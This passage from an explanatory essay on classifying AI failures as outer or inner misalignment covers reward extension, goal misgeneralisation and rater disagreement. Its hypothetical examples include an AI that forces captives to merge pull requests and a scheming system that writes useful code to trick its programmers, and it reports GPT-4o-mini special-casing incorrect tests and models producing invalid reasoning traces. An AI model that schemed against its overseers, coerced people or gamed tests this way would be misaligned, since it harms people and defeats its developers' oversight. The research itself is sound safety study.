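*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) tested the rules that OpenAI publishes for its own models. Three language models (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) each read the full rules, a user's request and an OpenAI model's response, then judged whether the response complied. Across 5,000 responses, Claude flagged 48.1% as violations or unclear, Gemini 36.5% and o3 35.5%. Pairs of raters agreed 68% to 77% of the time.

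That sounds fairly high, but raters who flagged responses at random would often agree by luck. The three models flagged about 40% of responses on average. If they had done so at random, two of them would have agreed with probability $0.4^2 + 0.6^2 = 0.52$. Their actual average was about 0.72, so they covered

$$\kappa = \frac{0.72 - 0.52}{1 - 0.52} \approx 0.42$$

of the distance between chance and perfect agreement. This is the value of Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure of agreement, that Zhang and colleagues report. They had designed the requests to force a choice between two values, so raters would probably agree more about everyday requests.

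In one case, a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change, and the OpenAI model provided one. o3 judged that the curriculum followed the rules because it contained nothing false. Claude judged that leaving out well-established theories broke the rules on factual accuracy. Both had the full curriculum, but they disagreed about whether an accurate but deliberately incomplete answer is factual.

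In another case, a user asked how a bank's algorithm assesses loans. This time o3 was the stricter rater. It flagged the answer for lacking a disclaimer about financial advice, while Claude accepted it as educational. Developers therefore couldn't correct for the disagreement by treating one rater as generally harsher. Zhang and colleagues checked such cases and concluded that most disagreements came from different readings of the rules rather than oversights.

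The rule for combining ratings also made a large difference. Among the requests on which OpenAI's models differed most, the raters found that all five models had failed to comply in 9.7% of cases if a majority had to flag each response, and in 49.4% if one flag was enough.

Disagreement also arises over requests that weren't designed to be difficult. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) applied 56 rules from Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a list of principles for the model's behaviour, to real conversations between people and chatbots. Five open-weight models judged whether each response complied. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two of those rules, including one that responses must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened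 in more than 85%. Most everyday requests have little to do with humanity's benefit, so perhaps the models disagreed about whether a response that didn't mention it had broken the rule.

He and colleagues found two ways to reduce disagreement, both borrowed from law. One was to tell every model to read the rules the same way, for example narrowly by their wording or broadly by their purpose. The other was to reword the rules. They had one model read each rule in twelve ways and scored the disagreement from 0, when all the readings gave the same verdict, to 1, when they split evenly. A rule that responses must "discourage and oppose" torture and other cruelty scored 0.265. Changing it to say that responses must not "promote or condone" such things lowered the score to 0.027.

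A soup recipe neither opposes nor condones torture, so it arguably breaks the original rule to oppose torture but clearly satisfies the reworded rule not to condone it. The new wording removed the doubt by making the recipe acceptable. Most of the seven people who reviewed the rewordings saw no substantial change in meaning, but He and colleagues acknowledge that more consistent verdicts don't guarantee that the rule does what its author intended.

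Those seven people were the only human judges in that study, and they didn't rate any conversations. In both papers, the figures on AI behaviour come from models. Luu's figures come from people, but they were judging a park. None of these figures show how often human raters would disagree about an AI system's behaviour in a very unfamiliar situation. Models might agree more than people do because they learned from similar text, or less because they misread rules that people find clear. The model results are more relevant to systems trained with models as raters, as in constitutional AI, where a model judges responses against written principles.

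People can settle a dispute about what a rule means by asking its writer or checking the writer's notes, if the writer had the case in mind. But if nobody had imagined an assistant that speaks as a dead man, the writer has no earlier intention to report and can only make a new decision.

### What the evaluator values

Suppose the widow and her daughter agree about everything that has happened, and agree that the voice deceives nobody. The widow thinks a year of comfort is worth more than her friends, and her daughter thinks the friends are worth more. Another recording or a clearer rule probably wouldn't change either woman's mind.

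Values sometimes change with experience. The journalist Christopher Hitchens considered waterboarding an acceptable way to interrogate people, then agreed to undergo it and quickly changed his mind. He must have already known that it was very unpleasant, so it is hard to say what fact he learned. This may be a reason to prefer judges who have had the experience in question, although daily conversations with a dead husband, for example, might make a judge dependent on them as well as better informed. People could reasonably disagree about which effect was stronger.

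Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety, has argued that human values may be unreliable in unfamiliar situations. Machine-learning systems often behave badly on inputs unlike their training data. People's moral instincts also developed in a narrow range of circumstances, and Dai sees no reason to expect them to do better. Far outside that range, they might produce "essentially random answers". Dai's example is a computer game that has accidentally evolved creatures that seem to be sentient. The player has to decide whether to switch it off. Leaving it on isn't necessarily the safe choice, because this might waste resources that could do more good elsewhere.

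A commenter asked how someone's values could be wrong about what that person values, since those values are the standard. Dai replied that it doesn't seem right to treat random behaviour as a person's real values. For a reward based on human judgement, this would mean that even a unanimous panel might not settle how the reward extends, because the same people might have agreed on the opposite answer if they had heard the arguments in a different order.

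Another researcher thought the comparison with machine learning was weaker than it seemed, because people can reason explicitly and notice when their instincts are unreliable, and explicit reasoning has worked well far from the conditions in which humans evolved. Dai thinks such reasoning might eventually reach the right answers, but is often wrong in the short or medium run and vulnerable to persuasive but false arguments. A rater who spends a few minutes on each case would get little benefit from it.

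Even if every evaluator has stable, considered values, it is hard to classify failures as outer or inner misalignment, because evaluators can disagree. The widow and her daughter could both reflect for years and still disagree. If Dai is right, even a single evaluator might not have one answer.

One response is to imagine a better judge, who lives in safe surroundings and has as much time to think as they want. But someone reasoning from a distance may understand a situation less well than the people in it. A defender can reply that the judge could choose any experience they thought would improve their views. But someone would still have to decide who the judge was at the start, and that could affect which experiences the judge chose and what they concluded.

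### Don't people disagree about ordinary cases too?

Raters also disagree about everyday conversations, as the dispute over what benefits humanity shows, but nobody concludes that those conversations have no reward. Disagreement about unfamiliar conversations may therefore seem to be weak evidence that they have none.

Training differs because it leaves a record of the rewards. If a user gave a conversation about crosswords a 7, the reward was 7. Another user might have given it a 4, and the first user might have been careless, but that affects only whether 7 was a *good* reward. The training algorithm still used the 7 to adjust the policy. The widow's conversations took place after training, so no rating of them was used to adjust the policy.

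The company could play the recordings to raters now, but it would first have to decide whom to ask and what to tell them.

When raters disagree during training and the company picks them at random, a conversation's score depends partly on who rates it. The original reward is then better described as a range of likely scores than as a single number. Developers can estimate that range from repeated ratings of similar conversations, but they have no such ratings for the widow's assistant.

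Disagreement about ordinary cases can make a failure easier to classify as outer or inner misalignment. Suppose the daughter would have given the crossword conversations a 3 where the users gave them an 8. Her judgement would conflict with the recorded rewards, so it wouldn't extend the original reward, and the developers could remove her from the table. The label is ambiguous when evaluators would have agreed about every conversation in training but disagree about the new ones.

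## Can a method decide how a reward should extend to new situations?

If evaluators who agreed throughout training disagree about a new situation, developers could let an algorithm extend the reward instead. Most proposed algorithms aim to make a system behave acceptably in unfamiliar surroundings rather than to classify a failure as outer or inner misalignment. For example, a robot that stops and asks for help when it reaches unfamiliar terrain has behaved well, even if nobody can say what the original reward for driving on would have been.

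### Treating the written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical engineer who writes a reward for a mobile robot. She wants the robot to reach a target quickly and avoid grass where it can. She expects only dirt paths and lawns, so she doesn't consider lava. If the robot later encounters lava and maximises her reward as written, it may drive into it.

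Their remedy is for the robot to treat the written reward as evidence about what the engineer wants, and to trust that evidence only for the environment she had in mind. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that lead to behaviour they like in the training environment. The robot can then reason backwards with Bayes' rule. Let $\tilde{w}$ be the weights that the engineer wrote for features such as grass, $\tilde{M}$ the training environment, and $\tilde{\phi}$ the average features of the behaviour that $\tilde{w}$ produces there. The probability that some other weights $w$ are the ones she really wants is

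$$P(w \mid \tilde{w}, \tilde{M}) \;\propto\; \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^{\top}\tilde{\phi})}{\tilde{Z}(w)}\,P(w).$$

Here $P(w)$ is the prior, the robot's belief about the true weights before it sees the written reward. $\beta$ measures how good the engineer is at writing rewards. $\tilde{Z}(w)$ sums the same exponential over every reward she could have written, so that a candidate $w$ doesn't become more probable just by rating all behaviour highly.

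The training map contains no lava, so no reward the engineer could have written would have led the robot to touch any. The lava weight is therefore multiplied by zero in both $\exp(\beta\, w^{\top}\tilde{\phi})$ and $\tilde{Z}(w)$, and has no effect on either. If the prior treats the weights as independent, seeing the engineer's reward doesn't change the robot's beliefs about whether lava is bad.

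A robot that maximised its average reward would ignore this uncertainty, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make it plan for the worst case. It draws a set of weights $w_i$ from the distribution above and picks the path $\xi$, with features $\phi(\xi)$, that does best under the least favourable of them:

$$\xi^{*} = \arg\max_{\xi}\, \min_{i}\, w_i^{\top}\phi(\xi).$$

Suppose the robot gets 10 points for reaching the target and loses 1 point for each step. The robot assigns equal probability to crossing a lava cell being worth −10, 0 or 10 points.

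| Route | Lava worth −10 | Lava worth 0 | Lava worth 10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 steps, one of them through lava | −4 | 6 | 16 | 6 | −4 |
| 8 steps, around the lava | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A robot that maximises the average over possible rewards will cross the lava, while one that plans for the worst case will take the detour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested cautious robots on grid maps where lava covered 5% of the cells. These robots entered the lava less often than robots that took the written reward literally, even when the robots had no lava detector and received only 50 raw numbers for each cell. The task became much harder when a classifier first sorted every cell into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier sometimes mislabelled lava as a target.

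The table would be the same if the strange cells held gold instead of lava. The robot would still go around them, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge.

The cautious rule also needs a reference point. The table measures both routes from zero, but someone could score them relative to the lava route. The lava route would then get 0 whatever lava is worth, and the detour would get 6, −4 or −14. The detour's worst case would be −14, below the lava route's 0, so a robot following the cautious rule would drive into the lava. The team tried three reference points and got the best results from the robot's average behaviour in training. They think this worked because the test maps were similar to the training map, a similarity that may be missing after a very large shift. They expect the right choice to vary with the situation.

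Someone also has to choose the prior. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that their method can't be expected to work unless the prior gives some weight to a reasonable approximation of the true reward. For example, if the robot saw terrain only as mixtures of red, green and blue, probably no set of weights on those colours would express what the engineer wants. A neutral prior is also hard to find. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) proves that a prior over rewards that is built for one environment can be biased in another.

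#### Asking the designer

The robot could ask about whatever the written reward leaves open. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a version of the flight-booking example in which Alice writes the reward herself. She penalises price and stops and sees her assistant correctly choose a \$7 non-stop flight, but forgets that she would pay \$3 to avoid flying at night. Even a person who knew only that Alice dislikes stops couldn't tell whether she would prefer a cheap night flight or a more expensive daytime one. So the method offers her two reward functions, one that would book a \$6 night flight and one that would book an \$8 daytime flight. She picks the second, which shows that the night flight bothers her more than the extra cost.

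In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) aim such questions at whatever a teacher neglected. In their example, a user shows a robot arm how to carry coffee, keeping the cup away from a laptop but paying little attention to how close it comes to a person. The robot works out from her demonstrations which features she neglected. It keeps what it learned about the laptop, drops what it seemed to learn about the person, and asks her to compare two movements that differ in their distance from the person. In simulations with few questions, this beat the standard method by up to 30.8%.

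Both methods need a list of features to ask about. Alice's assistant can ask about night flights because a programmer included "flies at night" in the list. Merker and colleagues also use a language model to label some features as irrelevant, such as the distance to an apple on the table, and set their weights near zero. A feature that became important only after a large shift might be missing from the list, or the language model might have labeled it irrelevant.

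#### Does this give the failure a label?

Suppose a robot takes its reward literally and drives into the lava. Inverse reward design estimates what the engineer *wanted*, and she didn't want the robot to do that. If we used that estimate to classify failures, nearly all of them would count as inner misalignment, as they did when evaluators asked what a reward ought to reward.

Someone could instead treat the three possible lava weights as the reasonable extensions of the written reward. If an average of 5 points counts as high, two of the three weights give the lava route a high score, so the failure is outer misalignment with probability two-thirds. But that probability comes entirely from the prior, because the written reward gave no evidence about lava. Inverse reward design can keep a robot out of the lava, but it doesn't determine how to classify the failure when a robot drives in.

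### Keeping several hypotheses about the reward

Ordinary training produces one extension of the reward without anyone choosing it. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes and then offered them pairs of unfamiliar objects. The agents tended to follow shape more than colour, and goals from an early stage of training influenced later ones. In Langosco's maze with the yellow gem and the red line, the agent followed colour instead. It would be hard to guess in advance which feature an agent will follow.

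Armstrong and colleagues developed a method that keeps more than one hypothesis about the reward. Their agent, ACE, trained on CoinRun levels with the coin at the right-hand end, where it saw which situations earned a reward. It then explored 50 levels with the coin moved, without receiving rewards, and saved images from the first 50 time steps of each. The algorithm compared these images with those from training and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin.

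The team tried two ways of using the two candidates. In one, a "prudent" agent maximised their average. In the other, a person looked at two images, each typical of a high score under one candidate, and chose the right one. The agent then trained for 100,000 time steps on the matching candidate.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the moved coin |
|---|---|
| Script that keeps moving and jumping right | 55.50% |
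| Ordinary trained policy | 59.13% |
| ACE, average of both candidates | 65.42% |
| ACE, after one answer from a person | 71.70% |

In the level where the ordinary policy jumped against the wall with the coin behind it, ACE went back for the coin. Even after a person had chosen the right reward, ACE missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels, presumably because it wasn't skilled enough to reach it.

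ACE is proprietary, and the paper doesn't explain how it arrives at its candidates. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, published a similar method for classifying images. Suppose every training photograph shows either a cow on grass or a camel on sand. A classifier could get them all right by looking at the animal or at the background. Lee and colleagues train one network with several outputs, or "heads", $f_1, f_2, \dots$, and minimise

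$$\sum_i E(f_i) + a \sum_{i \neq j} I(f_i, f_j) + b \sum_i S(f_i),$$

where $a$ and $b$ set how much the second and third terms count.

The first term makes every head fit the training labels. The second measures how much one head's answers on new, unlabelled photographs reveal about another's, so minimising it pushes the heads to rely on different features. Rewarding disagreement alone wouldn't do this, because a head that always gave the opposite answer to another head on new photographs would use the same features. The third term stops a head from giving the same answer to everything. The method then obtains the correct labels for the photographs on which the heads disagree most. A single labelled photograph of a cow in the desert could be enough to choose between a head that relies on the animal and one that relies on the background.

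#### Who chooses the hypotheses?

With enough detail, there are far more than two candidates. In the AXRP podcast interview *18 - Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong describes images that show either two zeros, one above the other, or two ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but each curve of each digit would also be enough to sort the images. Armstrong says that settling on only two hypotheses is "a human judgment of what features are important". New images can narrow the choice. If many show a zero above a one, separating the top digit from the bottom becomes useful. Narrowing the choice this way requires data from the new environment, and after a very large shift developers may have none until the system is already operating there.

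Someone also has to decide how to combine the hypotheses. Averaging them helped in CoinRun because an agent can get the coin and then carry on to the end. It would be disastrous in the pull-request case. Suppose the system can either write 1,000 useful requests, which free programmers merge, or force captives to merge 10,000 useless ones. The first plan earns 1,000 points under both the usefulness reward and the merge reward. The second plan earns 0 under the usefulness reward and 10,000 under the merge reward, so its average is 5,000 and the system would choose it.

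| Rule for combining the two rewards | Honest plan | Human farms |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Lower of the two | 1,000 | 0 |
| Sum of the logarithms of (1 + reward) | 13.8 | 9.2 |

A system that maximised the average would build the farms. Armstrong suggests rules with diminishing returns, such as adding logarithms, which favour the honest plan here. The host, Daniel Filan, objected that two extensions can be exact opposites. For example, someone might always want a high bank balance, or might want a high one until a certain date and a low one afterwards. After that date, no balance is good under both. Armstrong replied that it is reasonable to ignore a sudden reversal with no evidence behind it, as people ignore "grue", but accepted that cautious mixing fails when the hypotheses are strictly opposed.

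Caution also has a drawback, because the more possible rewards an agent allows for, the less guidance it gets about what to do. In *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021) found this tradeoff between conservatism and informativeness in every method they compared for handling conflicting rewards from two sources.

#### What the extra answer changes

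CoinRun was easy to label from the start. In the pull-request case, a programmer could compare a coerced merge with a useful pull request and tell the system to pursue usefulness. Evaluators might disagree about harder cases, but if the developers accept the programmer's answer here, coerced merges become part of training, and a reward for merges no longer fits everything in the training record. If the system built the farms anyway, the failure would clearly be inner misalignment.

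So asking in advance can let us classify later failures as outer or inner misalignment, but it does this by adding to the original reward. The answers don't show what the original reward would have given a system that had already built the farms.

Other remedies for goal misgeneralisation assume that the reward already extends correctly to new situations. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* studies training in which an adversary keeps choosing levels where the policy falls furthest short of the best possible score. For example, if a policy ignores the cheese in a maze and runs to the corner, the adversary moves the cheese away from the corner. The paper proves that a policy which nearly minimises its worst shortfall will also do nearly as well as possible on any mixture of levels the adversary could have chosen. But the proof requires a reliable reward in the levels where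 pursuing the goal and pursuing its proxy lead to different behaviour, and, as the paper notes, real reward functions may be wrong there.

### Translating a goal into a new model of the world

A system's description of the world can also change so much that its goal no longer refers to anything. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent that must keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If its programmers replace its classical model of physics with a quantum one, the new model may contain nothing that matches the old model's description of atoms. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the agent's model of what exists.

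An agent could avoid the crisis by caring only about its sensor readings, which don't change when its model of the world does. De Blanc rejects this because developers care about the world, and an agent that cares about a signal may manipulate it. In the pull-request case, this approach would mean choosing the merge button as the thing the agent cares about.

De Blanc's own proposal is to translate. Let $U$ be a utility function that gives a number to each state in the old model. If a map $\phi$ takes each state of the new model to a state of the old one, or to a mixture of several, then the new utility function is

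$$U_{\text{new}} = U \circ \phi.$$

To value a new state, the agent finds the old state that it corresponds to and looks up the value of that.

The difficulty is choosing $\phi$. De Blanc looks for a pair of maps, $\phi$ from new to old and $\psi$ from old to new, that let each model imitate the other. Let $T_0^x$ and $T_1^x$ be the old and new models' predictions of where action $x$ leads, and let $A_0$ and $A_1$ be their predictions of what the sensors will show. The maps should minimise

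$$\sum_x D(T_1^x \,\|\, \psi T_0^x \phi) + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\phi) + \sum_x D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi T_1^x \psi) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1\psi),$$

where $D$ measures how far one set of predictions is from another (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). The first term, for instance, is small if the agent can predict a move in the new model by translating into the old one, moving there, and translating back.

#### Two rooms

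Suppose a robot's old model contains a bright room and a dark room, and its only action takes it to the other room. It values the bright room at 1 and the dark room at 0. Its new model has two states, $p$ and $q$, which it describes in terms of photons, and the action again switches between them. With the bright room in the first row and $p$ in the first column, there are two obvious maps:

$$\phi_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \phi_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

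The map $\phi_1$ matches $p$ to the bright room, so it gives $p$ a value of 1 and $q$ a value of 0. The map $\phi_2$ does the opposite.

If the robot has a light sensor that reads high in $p$ and in the bright room, the criterion picks $\phi_1$. Under $\phi_1$, all the predictions match, so the total divergence is zero. Under $\phi_2$, the old model predicts a low reading wherever the new model assigns probability 1 to a high one, so the divergence is infinite.

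Without the light sensor, the robot's readings are the same in both rooms. Each map then gives a total of zero, because each model still predicts that the action leads to the other state. One map sends the robot to $p$ and the other sends it to $q$, and the criterion doesn't determine which map to use.

The criterion compares only predictions, so it may miss any difference that doesn't affect them. Suppose a new model distinguished conscious programs from unconscious ones that behaved the same way. The method would provide no basis for valuing them differently, though the difference might matter more than anything else in the model.

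#### The longer corridor

De Blanc tested the criterion on a robot that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end, but then discovers that there are five cells. A search from random starting points found several different maps between the new corridor and the old one. The best of ten runs matched each end to the same end of the old corridor, the second cell to the old second, and the fourth to the old third. It split the middle cell almost evenly between the old second and third. Under this map, the robot still wants to be at the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

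The result would be less obvious if the robot had wanted to stand in the *third* of the four cells. That cell was two steps from the left-hand end and one step from the right, but in the longer corridor those descriptions refer to different cells. De Blanc's map gives the fourth cell a value of 1 and the third about 0.5, so the robot would stand one step from the right, though a person could reasonably have meant two steps from the left.

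De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it isn't practical for large models. The corridor is also a mild case, because the new model only divides the same space more finely. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), a thesis from the University of Tartu, argues that carrying goals between models is many problems of differing difficulty, and that changes in granularity are only one kind. In the AXRP interview, Armstrong adds that some concepts have one clear successor and others have several. Inertial mass carried over from Newton to Einstein in essentially one form, while the everyday idea of temperature has at least two successors, the physicist's quantity and the sensation of feeling hot or cold.

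Unlike inverse reward design, translation can give a failure a definite label. De Blanc suggests that, before switching the agent on, programmers could specify the utility function in one model and translate it into every model the agent might adopt. The extension would then be part of the design, so a terrible action by the agent would be outer misalignment if the translated function valued it highly and inner misalignment if the function gave it a low value. This works only for models the programmers listed in advance, and the label depends on their criterion for a good map between models.

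### Replacing one reward with many requirements

A single reward leaves much unspecified, so developers could write many. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets designers write a separate reward for each of several environments. It treats each reward as evidence about one underlying reward, as inverse reward design does. In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) keep the requirements separate and ask whether a policy that meets some of them will meet the rest.

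They build on probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, the standard theory of when success on sampled examples extends to new examples from the same source. In their version, Aligned-PAC learning, the developers sample requirements as well as examples. Each requirement consists of a loss function $\ell$ that scores mistakes, a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of situations to test, and a threshold $\tau$, the highest average loss that is acceptable. If $\mathcal{T}$ is a distribution over requirements, the aim is to find a policy $\pi$ that minimises

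$$\mathbb{P}_{(\ell,\mathcal{D},\tau)\sim\mathcal{T}}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}[\ell(\pi,x)] > \tau\,\Big],$$

the probability of violating a randomly chosen requirement.

The main example is a self-driving car that learns to imitate human drivers. Hazards are rare, so the car could improve its average score by copying more exactly how people drift within a wide lane, even while getting worse at avoiding collisions. With separate requirements for ordinary driving and for hazards, it can't make up for failing one by exceeding the other.

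#### How many requirements does a test need?

To measure how well success carries over, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua square the amount by which a policy misses each threshold. Write $r_t(\pi)$ for the policy's average loss on requirement $t$, and $[a]_+$ for $a$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise. With all losses and thresholds between 0 and 1, the policy's risk on a distribution $\mathcal{Q}$ of requirements is

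$$R(\pi;\mathcal{Q}) = \mathbb{E}_{t\sim\mathcal{Q}}\,\big[r_t(\pi)-\tau_t\big]_+^2,$$

and the *mis-alignment gap* is

$$G(\pi) = R(\pi;\mathcal{T}) - R(\pi;\mathcal{T}_{\text{tr}}),$$

where $\mathcal{T}_{\text{tr}}$ gives equal weight to every training requirement. A large positive gap means that the policy's success in training was misleading.

Their first theorem gives the size of test needed to estimate the gap to within $\epsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$. The tester fixes the policy, draws $N$ fresh requirements from $\mathcal{T}$ and $N$ from the training set, and tries each on $k$ new examples, where

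$$N = \frac{8}{\epsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{4}{\delta} \quad\text{and}\quad k = \frac{1}{\epsilon},$$

with both rounded up to whole numbers.

For an error of 0.1 and a failure probability of 0.05, the first formula gives $8 \times 4.382 / 0.01 \approx 3{,}505.6$, so the tester needs 3,506 fresh requirements, with $k = 10$ examples for each. The whole test uses $2 \times 3{,}506 \times 10 = 70{,}120$ examples.

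Sampling only 3,506 requirements can put each risk estimate off by about 0.025. Judging each requirement on only ten examples can add up to another 0.025, because chance failures count against a policy and chance successes don't cancel them. Each estimate is therefore accurate to within 0.05, and the difference between two estimates to within 0.1.

An error of 0.1 allows violations larger than 0.1, because the violations are squared. A policy that meets every training requirement exactly but misses every requirement in the wider family by 0.3 has a gap of $0.3^2 = 0.09$, so the test could return an estimate of zero and still be within its stated error. Reducing the error to 0.01 would take 350,563 fresh requirements and about 70 million examples. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua have an estimator that needs far fewer examples when the error must be small, but they prove that in the worst case the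 number of requirements must still grow in proportion to $1/\epsilon^2$.

They also offer a pass-or-fail test that needs less data and would almost certainly catch this policy. To check that a policy violates at most 10% of requirements by more than 0.1, with the same failure probability, a tester needs 60 requirements and 35 examples of each. The policy passes only if it meets the threshold for every sampled requirement. A good policy might fail by chance, but one that violates more than 10% of requirements by more than 0.1 would pass at most 5% of the time.

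#### Who writes the family?

These guarantees apply only to the family $\mathcal{T}$ that the developers chose. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua point out that a large family can still leave out something important if its requirements are near-duplicates, and that the probability given to each requirement determines how much that requirement matters. They also leave open when *training* on some requirements leads a policy to meet others. Their theorems show how to test a finished policy, and how to train one to meet the requirements it has seen, assuming ordinary training works well enough for any weighting of those requirements.

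Suppose a policy meets all its training requirements but violates an unseen one from $\mathcal{T}$. The mis-alignment gap is the same whether we call this outer or inner misalignment, because the label depends on what we take the original reward to be. If the original reward was just the set of training requirements, it was incomplete, which suggests outer misalignment. If the original reward was the whole family $\mathcal{T}$, and the training requirements were only a sample to learn from, the failure is inner misalignment.

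Developers could remove this ambiguity by declaring before training that $\mathcal{T}$ is the specification. A failure would then be inner misalignment if any requirement in the family penalises it, and outer misalignment otherwise. This rule is clear, but it rests on an agreement about responsibilities, like the one proposed for the AI system that kidnapped people to make them ask it easy questions.

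The rule also depends on someone thinking of the right requirements. If the makers of the widow's assistant had written a family of requirements about medicines, recipes and crosswords, the assistant could pass 3,506 fresh ones without being tested on any about the voices of the dead. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI agent could look for missing requirements, but they don't know how to keep it from having the same blind spots as the system it is testing.

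## Can a failure be sorted by whether the feedback given in training was right?

Rohin Shah has described a "generalisation-based" way of sorting failures, which uses only the feedback that developers actually gave. If the feedback on the training data was bad, the failure is outer misalignment. If it was good and the system generalised badly anyway, the failure is inner misalignment. Unlike a method for extending a reward, this approach doesn't need scores for situations that training never covered.

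In the pull-request case, the programmers judged all 1,000 training requests correctly, so the human farms are inner misalignment, regardless of what feedback a coerced merge would deserve. The widow's assistant is also inner misalignment if the ratings of its conversations about medicines, recipes and crosswords were right, even if the widow and her daughter disagree about the dead husband's voice. An extra line in CoinRun's reward program that never ran wouldn't change CoinRun's label either, because the line never produced any feedback.

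Shah and colleagues describe goal misgeneralisation in similar terms, as pursuing an unintended goal "despite receiving correct feedback during training". In one of their games, an agent gains a point for each apple it eats and loses one whenever a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, which destroy monsters but earn no points. The team trained an agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters are almost always present, and tested it on 200-step episodes. Once the monsters were gone, it kept collecting shields and ate fewer apples than an agent trained on the long episodes. Every reward it had received was correct, so the failure is inner misalignment.

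The test also applies to systems without a reward function. Shah's team gave a language model called Gopher ten worked examples in which the model asked a user for the values of two unknowns and then did the arithmetic. When they asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?" All ten examples were correct, so this is inner misalignment too.

Shah also likes the definition because each label suggests a remedy. Developers can respond to outer misalignment by improving the feedback, and to inner misalignment by training on more varied situations or changing the learner's inductive biases. In the monster game, an agent trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost identically to the one trained on 200-step episodes. Under the usual test, developers who called the farms outer misalignment might correct the reward for coerced merges, but retraining on the same 1,000 requests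 would produce much the same system.

To judge the feedback on a pull request, developers may still need to ask hypothetical questions, such as what feedback a different request would have received if it had left out a feature because that feature would have created a security hole. But they can ask the programmers who judged the original request, and the question is about a situation that really occurred.

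### What counts as good feedback?

Under the simplest standard, good feedback rewards good actions and doesn't reward bad ones. A stricter standard also requires the system to have acted for the right reasons. Shah applied both standards to the two versions of the pull-request story.

| | Plain version | Scheming version |
|---|---|---|
| Good feedback rewards right actions | Inner | Inner |
| Good feedback rewards right actions done for right reasons | Ambiguous | Outer |
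| Most common answer in Shah's quiz | Outer | Inner |

By the stricter standard, the programmers gave bad feedback when they rewarded the scheming system, because it wrote useful requests to trick them. The plain version is ambiguous because it leaves out the system's reasons. Neither standard matches the answers researchers gave.

The stricter standard may leave very little inner misalignment. CoinRun's policy got the coin in training because it was running to the right. If a policy this simple can have reasons at all, then every reward it received was for the correct action done for the wrong reason, and the textbook case of inner misalignment becomes a case of outer misalignment. The same argument applies to any system that already had its unintended goal during training. Inner misalignment would remain only in systems whose reasons were good during training, or too unformed to judge,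 and went wrong later.

Steven Byrnes prefers the simpler standard. He classes both versions of the story as inner misalignment, because the programmers never rewarded behaviour they didn't want. But he thinks that training on external behaviour alone is almost certainly a terrible plan, and that "outer" and "inner" stop being meaningful once feedback depends on the system's thoughts too. Shah replied that the terms can stay meaningful if good feedback means whatever encourages the right action for the right reasons. Checking a system's reasoning for deception would then belong to outer alignment, although researchers have traditionally treated it as part of inner alignment.

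A standard for good feedback can also limit what evaluators are expected to notice. Suppose a programmer merges code with a flaw that no reviewer could have found. Under the simplest standard, rewarding the code was bad feedback because the code was bad. For formally defined tasks, Shah suggests counting feedback as good if the evaluator noticed every problem that someone could have demonstrated to them with a feasible amount of computation. Under that standard, merging the code was good feedback, and any resulting failure would be inner misalignment rather than outer.

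To give feedback on a model's reasons, evaluators must be able to observe them. Language models often write out their reasoning before an answer, and Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, tested whether this reasoning supports the answer. They trained small models only on valid reasoning, using synthetic school mathematics problems in which a program can check each step. On problems no longer than those in training, nearly all correct answers came with valid reasoning. On the longest problems, well beyond the training range, 31.6% of correct answers came with invalid reasoning, and over half of this invalid reasoning passed every check of syntax and arithmetic.

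Puduppully's team also trained models on reasoning taken from unrelated problems. These models still correctly answered 82% of problems within the training range, though none of the reasoning they wrote was valid. As the team acknowledges, a model that writes invalid reasoning may still be doing useful reasoning internally. An evaluator who reads only the text could therefore punish good reasoning or reward bad reasoning.

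### An experiment with perfect labels

Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, produced a failure that falls into different categories under the two standards. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, coding problems along with some tests, one of which was incorrect. A program can pass an incorrect test only by returning the wrong answer for that particular input. This is called special-casing, and the team counted it as a hack.

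They first had the model write solutions under instructions that encouraged hacking, and it hacked 28% of the time. They sampled ten solutions to each problem, kept only honest ones, and trained the model on these as if it had written them without the encouragement. They call this change of instructions recontextualisation. The final training set had 146 examples.

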